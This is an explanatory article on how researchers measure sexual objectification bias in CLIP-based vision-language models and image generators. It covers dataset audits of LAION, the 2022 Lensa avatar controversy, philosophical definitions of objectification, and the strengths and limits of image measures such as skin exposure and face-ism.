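# Measuring sexual objectification bias in vision-language and text-to-image models

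## How image-text models and image generators work

Sexual objectification bias in image models is a tendency to treat or depict women and girls, more than men and boys, as bodies for other people's use. Researchers look for it in two kinds of system. Vision-language models match images with text, for example by picking the photo that fits a caption or the label that fits a photo. Text-to-image generators produce a picture from a written prompt, and many of them contain part of a vision-language model. Both learn from images and captions that developers collect from the web, far too many for people to review. In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) borrowed the concept from psychology and conducted what they describe as the first systematic study of it in such models. They mainly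 studied CLIP, and most later work also involves CLIP in some way.

### How CLIP learns

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. Until then, the standard vision system learned to sort images into a fixed list of categories, using hand-assigned labels. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) replaced the labels with captions from the web. They first trained a model to predict the exact wording of each caption, but found this slow and switched to the easier task of matching each image in a set with its caption.

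Two neural networks do the work. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for a caption. A further step gives both lists the same number of entries and rescales them to length one. The result is an embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents an image or a text. Since pictures and sentences now occupy the same space, one can compare them by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two embeddings *a* and *b* point in the same direction:

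$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine between an image's vector and a caption's vector equals 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Both encoders start from random weights, so before training the cosine doesn't indicate whether a caption matches an image. For each batch of N image-caption pairs, training computes the cosine of every image with every caption. N of these pairings are true and N² − N are false, and each training step adjusts both encoders to raise the cosines of the true pairings and lower those of the false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion false pairings per step.

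With two pairs the arithmetic fits on a page. Take a photo of a dog with the caption "a dog on a beach", and a photo of a bridge with the caption "a bridge at night". Partway through training the four cosines might be these (the numbers are invented):

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a bridge at night" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Bridge photo | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The procedure divides each cosine by a "temperature", a number that starts at 0.07 and that training itself adjusts. Dividing by so small a number magnifies the differences. It then converts each row into probabilities. For the dog photo, the probability of the right caption is

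$$\frac{e^{0.30/0.07}}{e^{0.30/0.07} + e^{0.20/0.07}} \approx 0.81$$

and for the bridge photo it is about 0.61. The same calculation down the columns asks which photo belongs to each caption, and gives 0.67 for the dog caption and 0.76 for the bridge caption. The loss, the quantity that training tries to shrink, is the average of the negative logarithms of these four probabilities, here about 0.35. The hardest downward push lands on the 0.25, because the bridge photo with the dog caption is the false pair that comes closest to passing for a true one. Then the next batch arrives, and so on through the whole dataset 32 times.

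A cosine has little meaning by itself, because the loss depends only on how it compares with the alternatives. In the example, 0.30 is a fairly confident match. Tests of bias therefore compare one cosine with another. The loss also doesn't measure whether a caption is fair, or even accurate. If web pages describe pictures of women in sexual terms more often than pictures of men, placing the women's pictures nearer to those words lowers the loss. Wolfe and colleagues expected CLIP to be especially vulnerable to such bias for about this reason, because studies of popular media find that where women appear in sexualized settings, the accompanying language also tends to describe them as bodies.

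After training, CLIP can classify images without labeled examples. A user embeds the image and several candidate descriptions, then picks the description whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. Radford and colleagues trained eight versions with different image encoders. Other developers have used two of them, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, as components in their own systems.

### Three ways to build a generator on CLIP

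CLIP cannot generate images itself, so the most literal way to get pictures out of it is to use its cosine similarity to steer an image generator. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) does this with an existing generator, VQGAN. The method starts from random pixels. CLIP embeds the current image and the prompt, and the distance between the two embeddings serves as the loss. The method then makes a small change to VQGAN's internal representation of the image to reduce that distance, and repeats the process, 400 times in the published experiments. At each step it scores many randomly cropped and distorted copies of the image and averages the results, because the signal from a single copy is noisy. Neither model is trained further. The prompt influences the image only through CLIP, so if CLIP places sexualized images close to an innocent phrase, the optimization can move directly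 towards them, within the range of images VQGAN can produce.

Stable Diffusion's design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), by Robin Rombach and colleagues, and CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* describes the early versions. An autoencoder first compresses each training image to one-eighth of its height and width. Training adds random noise to the compressed image, and a network called a U-Net learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise the U-Net predicts, repeats this for dozens of steps, and decompresses the result.

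The text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 processes the prompt, and its weights stay frozen while the U-Net trains. The U-Net uses the encoder's output through cross-attention. It computes a "query" at each location in the half-finished image, and a "key" and a "value" from each piece of the prompt. The better a query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value flows into that location. According to the model card, the U-Net receives CLIP's output for every piece of the prompt, before CLIP condenses it into the single embedding that it compares with images. A bias test on the single embeddings therefore examines something closely related to what the generator uses, but not identical to it. The U-Net also learned what to draw from the pictures it trained on, so a sexualized image could stem from CLIP's representation of the prompt, from those pictures, or from both.

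In a third group of uses, CLIP is separate from the generator. Developers can use it to filter training data, keeping only images whose captions score high enough, or to compare several generated images and keep the one closest to the prompt. Reward models extend this ranking by scoring images for quality or human preference. One system can combine several of these roles with safety filters on the prompt or the output. For that reason, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues prefer the term text-to-image "systems" in *Stable Bias*, and they caution that it is hard to tell which module is responsible for the output.

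How far a result about CLIP applies to a newer generator depends on whether that generator still uses CLIP. Stability AI's *stable diffusion 3.5 large* description lists two CLIP text encoders, OpenCLIP-ViT/G and CLIP-ViT/L, alongside T5-xxl, a language model that Google trained on text alone. FLUX.2, a family of generators released in November 2025, uses a language-model encoder instead. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) announcement describes a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from the company Mistral, coupled to the network that makes the image, and Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists a Mistral 3 model as the text encoder. A measurement on CLIP's text encoder therefore applies directly to early Stable Diffusion and to one part of the input to version 3.5, but researchers would need to repeat it for FLUX.2. A generator without CLIP is not necessarily less biased, since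 a language model picks up associations from its own training text and the image-making network still learns from captioned pictures.

### The training data and what auditors found in it

OpenAI built CLIP's training set by searching public web sources for image-text pairs that matched any of 500,000 queries, mostly words and article titles from English Wikipedia. It included at most 20,000 pairs per query and collected 400 million in total. OpenAI released several of the trained models but not the data, so outsiders cannot count the sexual material in it.

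LAION, a non-profit organisation, built an open equivalent by collecting images and their alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Alt-text is the description that a web page attaches to an image, chiefly for people who use screen readers, though many sites write it to rank in search results. LAION released its first dataset, LAION-400M, in 2021 with about 414 million image-text pairs. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger dataset of 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion have English text and form the subset LAION-2B-en.

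The curators used CLIP to discard captions unrelated to their images, scoring English pairs with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and pairs in other languages with a multilingual version from other researchers. For LAION-5B, they dropped English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion images. This filtering is circular because developers then train new versions of CLIP, as well as image generators, on pairs whose image and text the existing CLIP already places close together.

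LAION-5B contains sexual content. Schuhmann and colleagues ran a classifier for "not safe for work" (NSFW) material, which operates on CLIP embeddings, and it flagged 3% of the dataset, or roughly 175 million images. They tagged these images rather than removing them, so that others could study the data, and recommended the dataset for academic research only. CompVis trained the first Stable Diffusion models on subsets of LAION-5B and warns of the adult material in the model card.

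The first audit came within weeks of LAION-400M's release. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, typed harmless words into the dataset's search portal. Words with even a weak link to women tended to return pornography, including "Aunty", "Mummy", "Abuela" (Spanish for grandmother), "Asian", and even "big" and "small". Some results showed rape scenes. But the portal ranked images with CLIP, so the search tool might have been at fault. The auditors therefore pulled every pair in the underlying records whose caption contained a given word, and counted how many also had one of seven explicit terms in the caption or web address.

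| Word in caption | Pairs | With an explicit term | Of those, flagged NSFW by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 |

LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the whole dataset was NSFW. Birhane and colleagues took the last column as a sign that LAION's NSFW flag was unreliable. They are probably right, but their own filter was crude, as they acknowledge. Its seven terms include "hot" and "adult". If the filter also matched letters inside longer words, "photo" and "hotel" would count as explicit, and the percentages would be too high. The filter would also miss any pornographic image with a bland caption and address. The counts still show that a lot of sexual language surrounds these three words in the data, which the portal alone could not show. The auditors also found ordinary-looking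 images with obscene captions. These could matter as much as the pornography for a model that learns by matching pictures to captions, because they tie everyday images to sexual words.

*Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a later audit that included LAION-2B-en, notes that nearly 30% of that subset, about 700 million pairs, consists of duplicates. CompVis took no extra steps to remove them, so an image that appears a hundred times influences training a hundred times. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) recount in *Who's in and who's out?* that Thiel identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, and that the dataset was taken down in December 2023.

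Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, a similar collection of 12.8 billion pairs whose curators, unlike LAION's, discarded what their NSFW detectors caught. Large quantities of images from sexually explicit websites still remained, even after CLIP-filtering. The CLIP filter also excluded pairs relating to older women and to younger men at higher rates, which would make the remaining women younger on average.

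None of these audits connects the data to a model's behaviour. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tried to make that connection in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They ran automatic detectors over nearly the whole dataset, drew some 277 million boxes around people, and labelled perceived gender in the roughly 200 million boxes that were large enough to judge. Using a linear fit, they could predict 60–70% of the gender bias they measured in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on LAION-400M from how often each gender appears alongside particular categories of people in the captions. This is good evidence that skewed data produces skewed models, but they measured only the pairing of genders with those categories, and sexual content may not transfer at the same rate.

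### Sexualization and objectification

The literature often uses "sexualization" and "sexual objectification" interchangeably, but the terms need separate meanings. Sexualization is depicting a person in a sexually suggestive way, through undress, pose or framing, and it is what most audits of generated images score. Sexual objectification is treating a person as a body or a set of body parts for others' use. Wolfe and colleagues define it in nearly those terms, though scholars disagree about the definition. Sexualization is largely visible in a picture, but objectification concerns how someone regards or uses the person, so a picture gives only clues to it, such as a torso cropped at the neck. The two often coincide, but a classifier that scores nudity may give the same mark to that torso and to a woman in a revealing dress who appears as a full character, with a face, a mood and something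 to do.

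## The Lensa avatar app and what users' reports could show

In late 2022, millions of people used Stable Diffusion through Lensa, a photo-editing app from Prisma Labs. The app had existed since 2018, and in November 2022 the company added Magic Avatars, a feature that turned selfies into stylised portraits in themes such as "fairy princess" and "astronaut". Users uploaded 10 to 20 photographs, chose "male", "female" or "other", and paid between $3.99 for 50 images and $7.99 for 200. *'Magic' AI Avatars Are Already Losing Their Charm* (O'Brien, 2022) reported the company's figure of more than 17 million downloads since the launch. By then, many women were complaining that the app had given them larger breasts, narrower waists or no clothes in portraits made from ordinary photographs.

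### How the app learned a user's face

Stable Diffusion draws an arbitrary woman when the prompt mentions one, so it needs further training to draw a particular woman. Prisma Labs' *Lensa's Magic Avatars Explained* outlines how the app did this. For each order, Lensa made a fresh copy of Stable Diffusion, trained it on the user's photographs for about ten minutes, generated the avatars, and then deleted both the copy and the photographs.

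The company's description does not name the training method, but a technique published that August, *DreamBooth* (2022), does the same job and gives a fair idea of how it could work. The developer picks a class word, such as "woman", and an invented identifier, written here as [S\*]. As *DreamTuner* (2023) explains in describing a similar procedure, training uses two sets of pairs: photographs of the user with the caption "a woman [S\*]", and ordinary images with the caption "a woman". As in Stable Diffusion's original training, the network learns to predict the noise added to each image. In simplified form the loss is

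$$L = \lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x, \text{"a woman [S*]"}) \rVert^2 + \lambda \, \lVert \epsilon' - \hat{\epsilon}(x', \text{"a woman"}) \rVert^2$$

Here *x* is a noisy photograph of the user, *x′* a noisy ordinary image, *ε* and *ε′* the noise added to each, and *ε̂* the network's prediction. The first term ties the identifier to the user's face. The second, weighted by λ, guards against a failure that *The Big Data Myth* (2023) describes, in which the model learns to draw one person and loses what it had learned about how people in general look. DreamBooth also trains the CLIP text encoder, which was previously frozen.

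The ordinary images in the second term usually come from the original model, which generates them from the class word alone. If the original model tends to sexualize "a woman", this term trains the personalized copy to do the same. Selfies also show little of the body, so the network has to fill in most of it from what it associates with women and with the requested style. It is unknown whether Lensa worked exactly this way, but it must have filled in the body somehow whenever it turned a headshot into a full figure. There is also evidence that the original model contributed. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion, given only a prompt for "woman", returned a warning of potential NSFW content in one or more images.

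Lensa's users did not write prompts. Artnet News reported that the app applied its own prompts for each portrait style. These prompts probably also varied with the gender setting.

### The testers' results

Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter at MIT Technology Review who has Asian heritage, published the most detailed count of sexualized avatars on 12 December 2022. Of her 100 avatars, 16 were topless and another 14 showed her in extremely skimpy clothes and overtly sexualized poses. Many looked like generic Asian women from anime or video games, and she could not recognise herself in them. A colleague with Chinese heritage had similar results, while a white female colleague got only a couple of nudes and some hints of cleavage. Results from three people in one newsroom cannot establish a racial difference, though larger studies have since found that image generators sexualize some groups of women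 more than others.

Heikkilä also ran her photographs through the male setting. This time she got clothed avatars in neutral poses, several wearing the white coat of a doctor or chef. In MIT Technology Review's newsletter, she guessed that the setting had applied different prompts. The male setting still produced some female nudes and sexualized poses, so the photographs, or what the retrained copy had learned from them, seem to have affected the results too. She gave no count for this second run.

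Olivia Snow, a research fellow at the University of California, Los Angeles, uploaded pictures of herself at academic conferences and received nudes, according to *Avatars Gone Wild*, a summary of the journalists' tests. She then tested the app's adults-only rule by uploading photographs from her childhood, and the app returned sexualized images from those as well.

After getting nude avatars of herself, Alaina Demopoulos of the Guardian tried photographs of three historical women. Mishcon de Reya's *Misogynistic data sets and Magic Avatars* (2022) reports that the aviator Amelia Earhart appeared naked, leaning on what looked like a bed; the feminist writer Betty Friedan became "nymph-like" and "full-chested"; and Shirley Chisholm, the first Black woman elected to the US Congress, gained a wasp waist. Chiriguayo and Ta, in *Lensa AI portrait app may be using old beauty standards*, add Demopoulos's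 observation that the avatars looked very young, although most of the photographs showed the women nearer middle age. This test has one advantage over the others, because the subjects could not have posed for the app. It would have been far more informative with three equally famous men for comparison, but the published accounts mention only the women.

Sarah White, a technology executive whom O'Brien interviewed, came closest to testing whether the uploaded photographs affected the avatars. She bought three batches of avatars, 350 images in total, and uploaded a different set of photographs for each. One set included some full-length pictures, and another showed only her face. She was fully clothed in all of them, but a number of the avatars were topless, and most exaggerated her breasts or waist. Revealing photographs were clearly not necessary to produce such images, but without a count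 for each batch we can't tell whether the choice of photographs made any difference.

### What the companies replied

Prisma Labs' FAQ addressed why female users tended to get an over-sexualized look. Guinness quotes the company's answer in *The good and the bad of Lensa's AI portraits*: "occasional sexualization is observed across all gender categories, although in different ways." A spokesperson told Heikkilä much the same. Even if other users were sometimes sexualized, that doesn't answer the complaint, which was about how often it happened to women. Prisma Labs gave no figures, although it was better placed than anyone to compare the rates because it generated every batch and knew which setting each customer had chosen.

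Second, the company blamed the training data. It said that Stable Diffusion had learned from unfiltered web data, so neither Prisma Labs nor Stability AI could have consciously applied any bias, and it told the games and culture site Polygon that "AI is holding a mirror to our society." The audits of LAION support part of this argument. But a company can be responsible for bias it did not intend, and Prisma Labs chose the model and wrote the prompts. Ryan Steed, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University who studies bias in image generators, pointed out to Heikkilä that someone has to choose the data, build the model and decide whether to reduce its biases.

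Prisma Labs' next step also weakened the argument. On 13 December, according to Polygon's *Lensa's viral AI art creations were bound to hypersexualize users* (2022), the company announced that it had adjusted several parameters of the model to make nude avatars less likely, and had added a second layer to blur any that got through. If it could do this within about two weeks of the first complaints, the images were not a fixed consequence of the training data. It is unclear how well the changes worked. Polygon's writer, who is Taiwanese and white, ordered 100 avatars that day and received no nudes and one image with "random cleavage", but she had no earlier batch to compare them with.

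The company responded to Snow's findings by saying that she had "explicitly and intentionally violated" its terms of use. She had done so, because the terms excluded photographs of children, but the app enforced that rule by asking users to tick a box.

Stability AI shifted the responsibility to the app. Its spokesperson told Heikkilä that the original Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter, which Lensa did not appear to have used, because the filter would have removed such outputs. This inference from the avatars assumes that the filter works reliably. Even a perfect nudity filter might have caught only the 16 topless images in Heikkilä's set and let through many of the other 14. Filtering outputs also hides some images from the user without changing the model that generates them.

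### How the press framed it

In *A.I. is holding a mirror to our society*, Miltner (2024) analysed 135 English-language articles about Lensa from 11 countries, published between November 2022 and July 2023. She found 83 of them in a news database and the other 52 by following links, and removed duplicates and syndicated copies. An article could belong to more than one theme.

| Theme | Articles | Share |
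|---|---|---|
| Predatory data practices (artists' work, users' photographs) | 75 | 56% |
| Biased content (sexualization, racial stereotypes, lightened skin) | 63 | 47% |
| User behaviour (celebrities, vanity, body image) | 50 | 37% |

Sexualization drove the peaks in press coverage, which came on 8 December, shortly after TechCrunch and WIRED reported explicit avatars, and on 13 December, the day after Heikkilä's article. Miltner mainly argues that the press described the harms at length but treated them as unavoidable, which she calls a "discourse of inevitability". She says articles blamed the sexualized images almost entirely on Stable Diffusion and its training data, and the remedy they offered users was to avoid the app. She argues that this suited the companies, because people don't expect a firm to fix a problem they think is unavoidable.

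Miltner's reading fits Prisma Labs' mirror remark very well. It fits Heikkilä's article, one of the most influential in the set, less well, because Heikkilä featured Steed's objection prominently and accused the developers of choosing to put men in space suits and women in G-strings. Miltner's themes are also one researcher's interpretation. She studied the coverage, so her percentages measure how often journalists wrote about biased avatars, not how often the app made them.

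Her most useful finding for judging the evidence is that there were few original tests. The topics of the critical articles came from a handful of pieces in American technology publications, which others then linked to and repeated. The 63 articles on biased content therefore represent far fewer than 63 independent observations. Some details also changed as they were repeated. *Avatars Gone Wild* refers to Heikkilä's one white colleague as "white women", and Miltner's own article swaps Heikkilä's counts, giving 14 topless avatars and 16 skimpy outfits.

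### How much the reports can establish

The reports leave little doubt that Lensa sexualized women who had not asked for it. Several people independently got sexualized avatars from ordinary photographs, and both companies responded as though the problem was real. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that the app sometimes did this.

Users' reports can't establish how often Lensa produced sexualized avatars. Users chose which avatars to post and reporters chose whom to interview, and it isn't obvious whether this selection makes the rate look too high or too low. Users had reason to complain about shocking avatars but also to show off flattering ones, and some transgender users described avatars that affirmed their gender. Heikkilä's count avoids this problem within her own set because she reported on all 100 images. If the images were independent draws, a 95% confidence interval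 around her 30% would run from about 22% to 40%. That interval applies only to further images of her from the same retrained copy of the model, not to images of other women, and her white colleague's results seem to fall well below it.

Nor can they isolate the effect of gender. A tester could vary two things, the photographs and the gender setting, and the published tests cover only part of the grid:

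| | Female setting | Male setting |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's photographs | Heikkilä: 30 of 100 sexualized | Heikkilä: clothed, neutral avatars and some female nudes, no count |
| Man's photographs | No reported test | Impressions from users, no count |

The lower left cell would help most. If avatars made from a man's photographs under the female setting were also half-dressed, the setting and its hidden prompts would be the likely cause. If they weren't, the more likely cause would be how the model processes a woman's face. An outsider who sees only the finished avatars cannot tell whether a difference between male and female avatars comes from Stable Diffusion, the retraining, Prisma Labs' prompts or the absence of a filter.

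A controlled test would have to add several things:

- It would recruit women and men by a fixed rule, match their photographs for age, ethnicity, clothing and framing, and score every image the system returns.
- Each person's photographs would go through both gender settings.
- The testers would write the prompts themselves and keep them identical except for the gender word. In practice this means running their own personalized copies of Stable Diffusion, alongside the original model, to see what the retraining adds.
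- They would run the system with the safety filter on and off, and record how many images it blocks. Otherwise a model that draws many nudes behind a strict filter looks the same as one that draws none.
- The analysis would count people as well as images, because avatars from one retrained copy resemble each other. With *n* people, *m* images each and a correlation ρ between images of the same person, the effective sample size is *nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). For 20 people with 100 images each and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the 2,000 avatars are worth about 96 independent ones.
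- The test would fix the version of the model and repeat the measurement later, since Lensa itself changed in the middle of the controversy. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, took this precaution in a study of how three generators portray women. They collected 1,344 images at two points in time and registered their analysis plan in advance.
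- Raters who don't know the purpose of the test would need a written rule for what counts as sexualized. Heikkilä's category "topless" works for women, but a bare-chested male superhero is topless too, and few people would score him the same way.

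## Definitions of objectification and the image features used to stand for them

A written rule for raters has to start from a definition of objectification, but philosophers and psychologists have produced several that conflict. Auditors also need something they can score thousands of times, so they use a visible feature, such as bare skin, as a proxy. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the concept its users intend. It can fail by leaving out part of the concept or by picking up something else, such as bare skin in an ordinary beach photo.

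### Ten ways to treat a person as a thing

"Sexual objectification" began as a technical term in feminist theory, associated with Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin, and was in everyday use by 1995. That year, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum identified seven features of treating a person as an object in *Objectification*. Rae Langton added three more in *Sexual Solipsism* (2009). The definitions below largely follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification*. The last column gives examples of what an auditor might look for.

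| Feature | Treating a person as | Possible clue in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | a tool for one's own purposes | a model draped over a car for sale |
| Denial of autonomy | lacking self-determination | someone else undressing her |
| Inertness | lacking agency, perhaps activity | a limp or idle pose |
| Fungibility | interchangeable with other objects | a row of near-identical bodies |
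| Violability | someone whose boundaries others may break | a view through a keyhole |
| Ownership | something one can own | rarely visible |
| Denial of subjectivity | someone whose feelings need not count | a blank face, or none |
| Reduction to body (Langton) | identical with a body or its parts | a torso without a head |
| Reduction to appearance (Langton) | mattering mainly for her looks | a decorative figure with nothing to do |
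| Silencing (Langton) | unable to speak | rarely visible |

LSE's *Presence of Mind* points out that neither philosopher was looking for a single essence of objectification. Any one feature can be enough, and a case may show several. This suits philosophical analysis, but the list gives raters no rule for deciding whether a picture with two faint clues counts as objectifying.

The table does not include nudity. An employer who treats a cleaner as a tool objectifies her without sexualizing her. Nussbaum holds that context makes objectification sexual, so nudity is neither necessary nor sufficient for sexual objectification.

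Nussbaum also held that objectification can be harmless. Her best-known example is using a lover's stomach as a pillow, which is harmless if the lover doesn't mind and is treated as more than a pillow in the relationship as a whole. Most writers on the subject instead consider objectification morally problematic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. MacKinnon and Dworkin, drawing on Kant, made this argument against pornography. The seven features may also not be equally bad. In *Understanding Objectification*, Papadaki (2012) examines what is wrong with each and whether using people as instruments is wrong in a special way. If Nussbaum is right, an audit that counts objectifying images needs a further reason to call them harmful, such as the lack of consent in the Lensa case.

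Another of Nussbaum's examples shows a problem with any measure based only on pixels. *Playboy* printed pictures of the actress Nicollette Sheridan playing tennis, with the caption "Why We Love Tennis". A sports page could have printed the same photographs with the score. If objectification is a way of treating someone, the magazine and its readers objectified her, and no classifier could detect that from the photographs alone. Generated images add another difficulty, because a picture of an arbitrary woman depicts nobody whom the user could mistreat. One can still say that generating many such pictures treats women in general as bodies, but that claim concerns the whole set of outputs and how people use them, so scoring images one at a time doesn't test it.

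### Effects on women and on viewers

Psychologists have mostly studied what objectification does to people. In 1997, Barbara Fredrickson and Tomi-Ann Roberts proposed objectification theory, which argued that a culture that constantly inspects women's bodies teaches girls to look at themselves as an observer would. They called this self-objectification and predicted that it would lead to shame and anxiety, and over time to more depression and eating disorders. On this account, images matter because girls and women grow up among them. Testing the theory means measuring people before and after exposure to images, which an audit of an image generator does not do.

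Later experiments studied how viewers perceive people. Sarah Gervais and colleagues borrowed a test from research on object recognition. People usually have more trouble recognising an isolated part of a person than the whole person, but they recognise parts of objects, such as houses, quite well by themselves. In their 2012 experiments, participants recognised women's sexual body parts in isolation more readily than men's, as if they had stored the women's bodies as separate parts. Nathan Heflick and Jamie Goldenberg studied the denial of mental states. In 2009 they asked people to write about either Sarah Palin's appearance or Palin as a person, and those who wrote about her appearance rated her as less competent and less fully human. Both groups were thinking about the same fully clothed politician, so the difference came from the instruction.

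In 2019, Philippe Bernard and colleagues concluded from brain-recording experiments that suggestive posture, not revealing clothing, leads viewers to process a body as they would an object (cited in Tores, Sassatelli and colleagues, *Visual Objectification in Films*, 2024). If that holds up, bare skin is the wrong feature to measure for objectification in this sense.

Both the picture and the viewer can contribute to objectification, and eye tracking is one way to separate their effects. In *Framing Perception*, Maradia, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of 91 heterosexual engineering students in India, 68 of them men, during two music videos. One was an "item song", a sexualized dance number common in Indian films, and the other was a traditional dance. Viewers looked at the dancer's torso for an average of 1,729 milliseconds in close-ups from the item song, compared with 153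 in close-ups from the traditional dance. Even the students who generally looked least at the dancer's body shifted their gaze towards it after some cuts. In long shots, where viewers had more to look at, they did not look significantly longer at the torso than at the head in either video. The camera's framing therefore seems to have strongly influenced where viewers looked. But the experiment used only one video of each kind, and the two also differed in costume and choreography. Looking at a torso that fills the screen is also weak evidence that someone regards the dancer as an object.

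### What each image feature captures

A nudity detector returns a score for how much sexual content an image appears to contain. This score stands for sexualization, and it comes closest to measuring objectification when the imagery is explicit and nobody requested it. The detector misses everything in the table above that can happen to a clothed person. Its mistakes may also differ between women and men, which would distort any comparison of the two.

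The skin exposure ratio is more transparent. Software marks the pixels that belong to the person, then those that show bare skin on the body:

$$\text{skin exposure ratio} = \frac{\text{pixels of visible body skin}}{\text{pixels of the visible person}}$$

If a figure covers 100,000 pixels and 55,000 of them show body skin, the ratio is 0.55. Dividing by the person's area rather than the whole image gives a distant figure the same score as a near one. Auditors have to decide whether to count the face as skin, because an ordinary passport photo scores very high if they do. They also need software that detects dark and light skin equally well. Researchers can use the ratio to track whether a model gradually produces images of people wearing less clothing, as studies of reward models do, but it doesn't account for setting, pose or framing.

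Clothing labels, such as "bikini" or "suit", add some of the missing context if the auditor also records the setting. Many psychological experiments vary clothing, and Wolfe and colleagues tested CLIP with photographs of dressed and partly undressed women. But these labels indicate sexualization better than objectification, and, like "topless", they can mean different things for women and men.

Cropping comes closer to Langton's reduction to body. An image that shows a woman only from the neck down hides her expression and identity, and makes her easier to swap for another. Many such images are innocent, including most of those in clothing catalogues. They are also hard to detect, because software often finds people by their faces. Tores, Ancarani and colleagues (2025) warn in *MObyGaze* that person detectors and pose estimators may miss people in shots of headless bodies. An audit that uses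 a face detector to select images of women will drop the headless images it should count.

*Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021) applied such a measure to Twitter's automatic cropping software, which chose the most eye-catching part of a photo for the preview. Users had complained that it favoured women's bodies. The audit used 100 tall celebrity photographs of each gender, selected because they probably showed the whole body and had more than one eye-catching region. At most three crops per gender missed the head, and in those the software may have been responding to jersey numbers or badges. This is evidence against a large bias, but with 3 in 100 the true rate could be as high as about 8%, and the paper calls the analysis preliminary.

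A face-to-body ratio replaces the yes-or-no question about the head with a scale. Dane Archer and colleagues introduced it in 1983 under the name "face-ism", after finding that published photographs gave more prominence to men's faces and to women's bodies:

$$\text{face-ism index} = \frac{\text{distance from top of head to chin}}{\text{distance from top of head to lowest visible part of body}}$$

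A picture of a head alone scores 1 on the index, and a standing adult shown at full length scores about 0.13. The index fits the research on denied mental states because viewers look to the face for thoughts and feelings. It doesn't depend on clothing, so it doesn't measure sexual content. A pornographic close-up of a face scores 1, while a full-length photograph of an astronaut scores as low as a pin-up.

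Pose and camera angle relate to inertness, reduction to body and Bernard's findings. An auditor can record whether the person is doing something, whether their back is arched, or whether the camera points up from the floor. These features are harder to score than visible skin because they need interpretation, since an arched back means something different in a gymnast.

An auditor could use a vision-language model to interpret an image by asking it whether the woman pictured is sexualized or presented as a person. The question could in principle be worded to fit any of the accounts of objectification, but the answer depends on what the model learned from captioned web images, the same kind of source that may have biased the generator. Human raters avoid this circularity, and they can be asked about agency or personality as easily as about nudity. But they disagree with one another, and many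 studies ask them only how sexual a picture looks.

### A swimmer and a sweater

A model might generate two pictures of women. The first shows a swimmer in a racing swimsuit standing upright behind her starting block, goggles in hand, looking down the lane, with her whole body in the frame. The second shows a woman in a sweater and jeans standing with one hip pushed out, cropped at the neck and knees, with her chest at the centre. Each figure covers 100,000 pixels. Body skin takes up 55,000 of those pixels in the first picture and 3,000 in the second, where only one hand is bare.

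| Measure | Swimmer | Clothed woman without a head | Which looks more objectified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity detector | may flag her | lets her pass | Swimmer |
| Skin exposure ratio | 0.55 | 0.03 | Swimmer |
| Clothing label | "swimsuit" | "sweater, jeans" | Swimmer |
| Face outside the frame | no | yes | Clothed woman |
| Face-ism index | about 0.13 | undefined, or 0 | Clothed woman, if scored 0 |
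| Pose and camera angle | upright, about to race | idle, chest at the centre | Clothed woman |
| Vision-language model | probably "no" if it recognises the race | depends on the question | Unclear |
| Human raters | probably low | depends on the question and the rater | Probably the clothed woman |

Every measure based on skin or clothing ranks the swimmer higher, and those based on framing and pose rank the other woman higher. An auditor who compared two generators by skin exposure alone would prefer one that produces headless torsos in knitwear to one that produces athletes. Averaging the scores would hide the disagreement by placing both pictures in the middle. Reporting undress, framing and pose separately, and naming the one that a given claim rests on, makes more sense. Even then, none of the measures in the table would detect a magazine printing the swimmer's picture with a caption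 like *Playboy*'s.

### Teaching models an expert definition

A group of French computer scientists and media scholars has tried a more direct approach. They wrote a detailed definition, had experts apply it to films, and trained models on the results. A later paper from the project, *Leveraging multimodal explanatory annotations for video interpretation with Modality Specific Dataset* (2025), summarises the definition as portraying a character "as an object of desire or service rather than as an active subject". This is broader than sexual objectification because it can include a woman who appears only to cook and do laundry.

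For their first dataset, ObyGaze12, Tores and colleagues drew on film studies and psychology to write a thesaurus of eight visual concepts: type of shot, look, body, posture, clothing, appearance, expression of emotion, and activity. Each comes with examples. "Look" includes watching someone without their knowledge, and "clothing" includes pumps worn for running. Annotators marked the concepts they saw and gave each scene one of four levels:

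- Easy Negative: no element from the thesaurus.
- Hard Negative: some elements, but they do not objectify the character.
- Not Sure: the scene suggests objectification, but the thesaurus does not fully fit it.
- Sure: the elements are there and they objectify the character.

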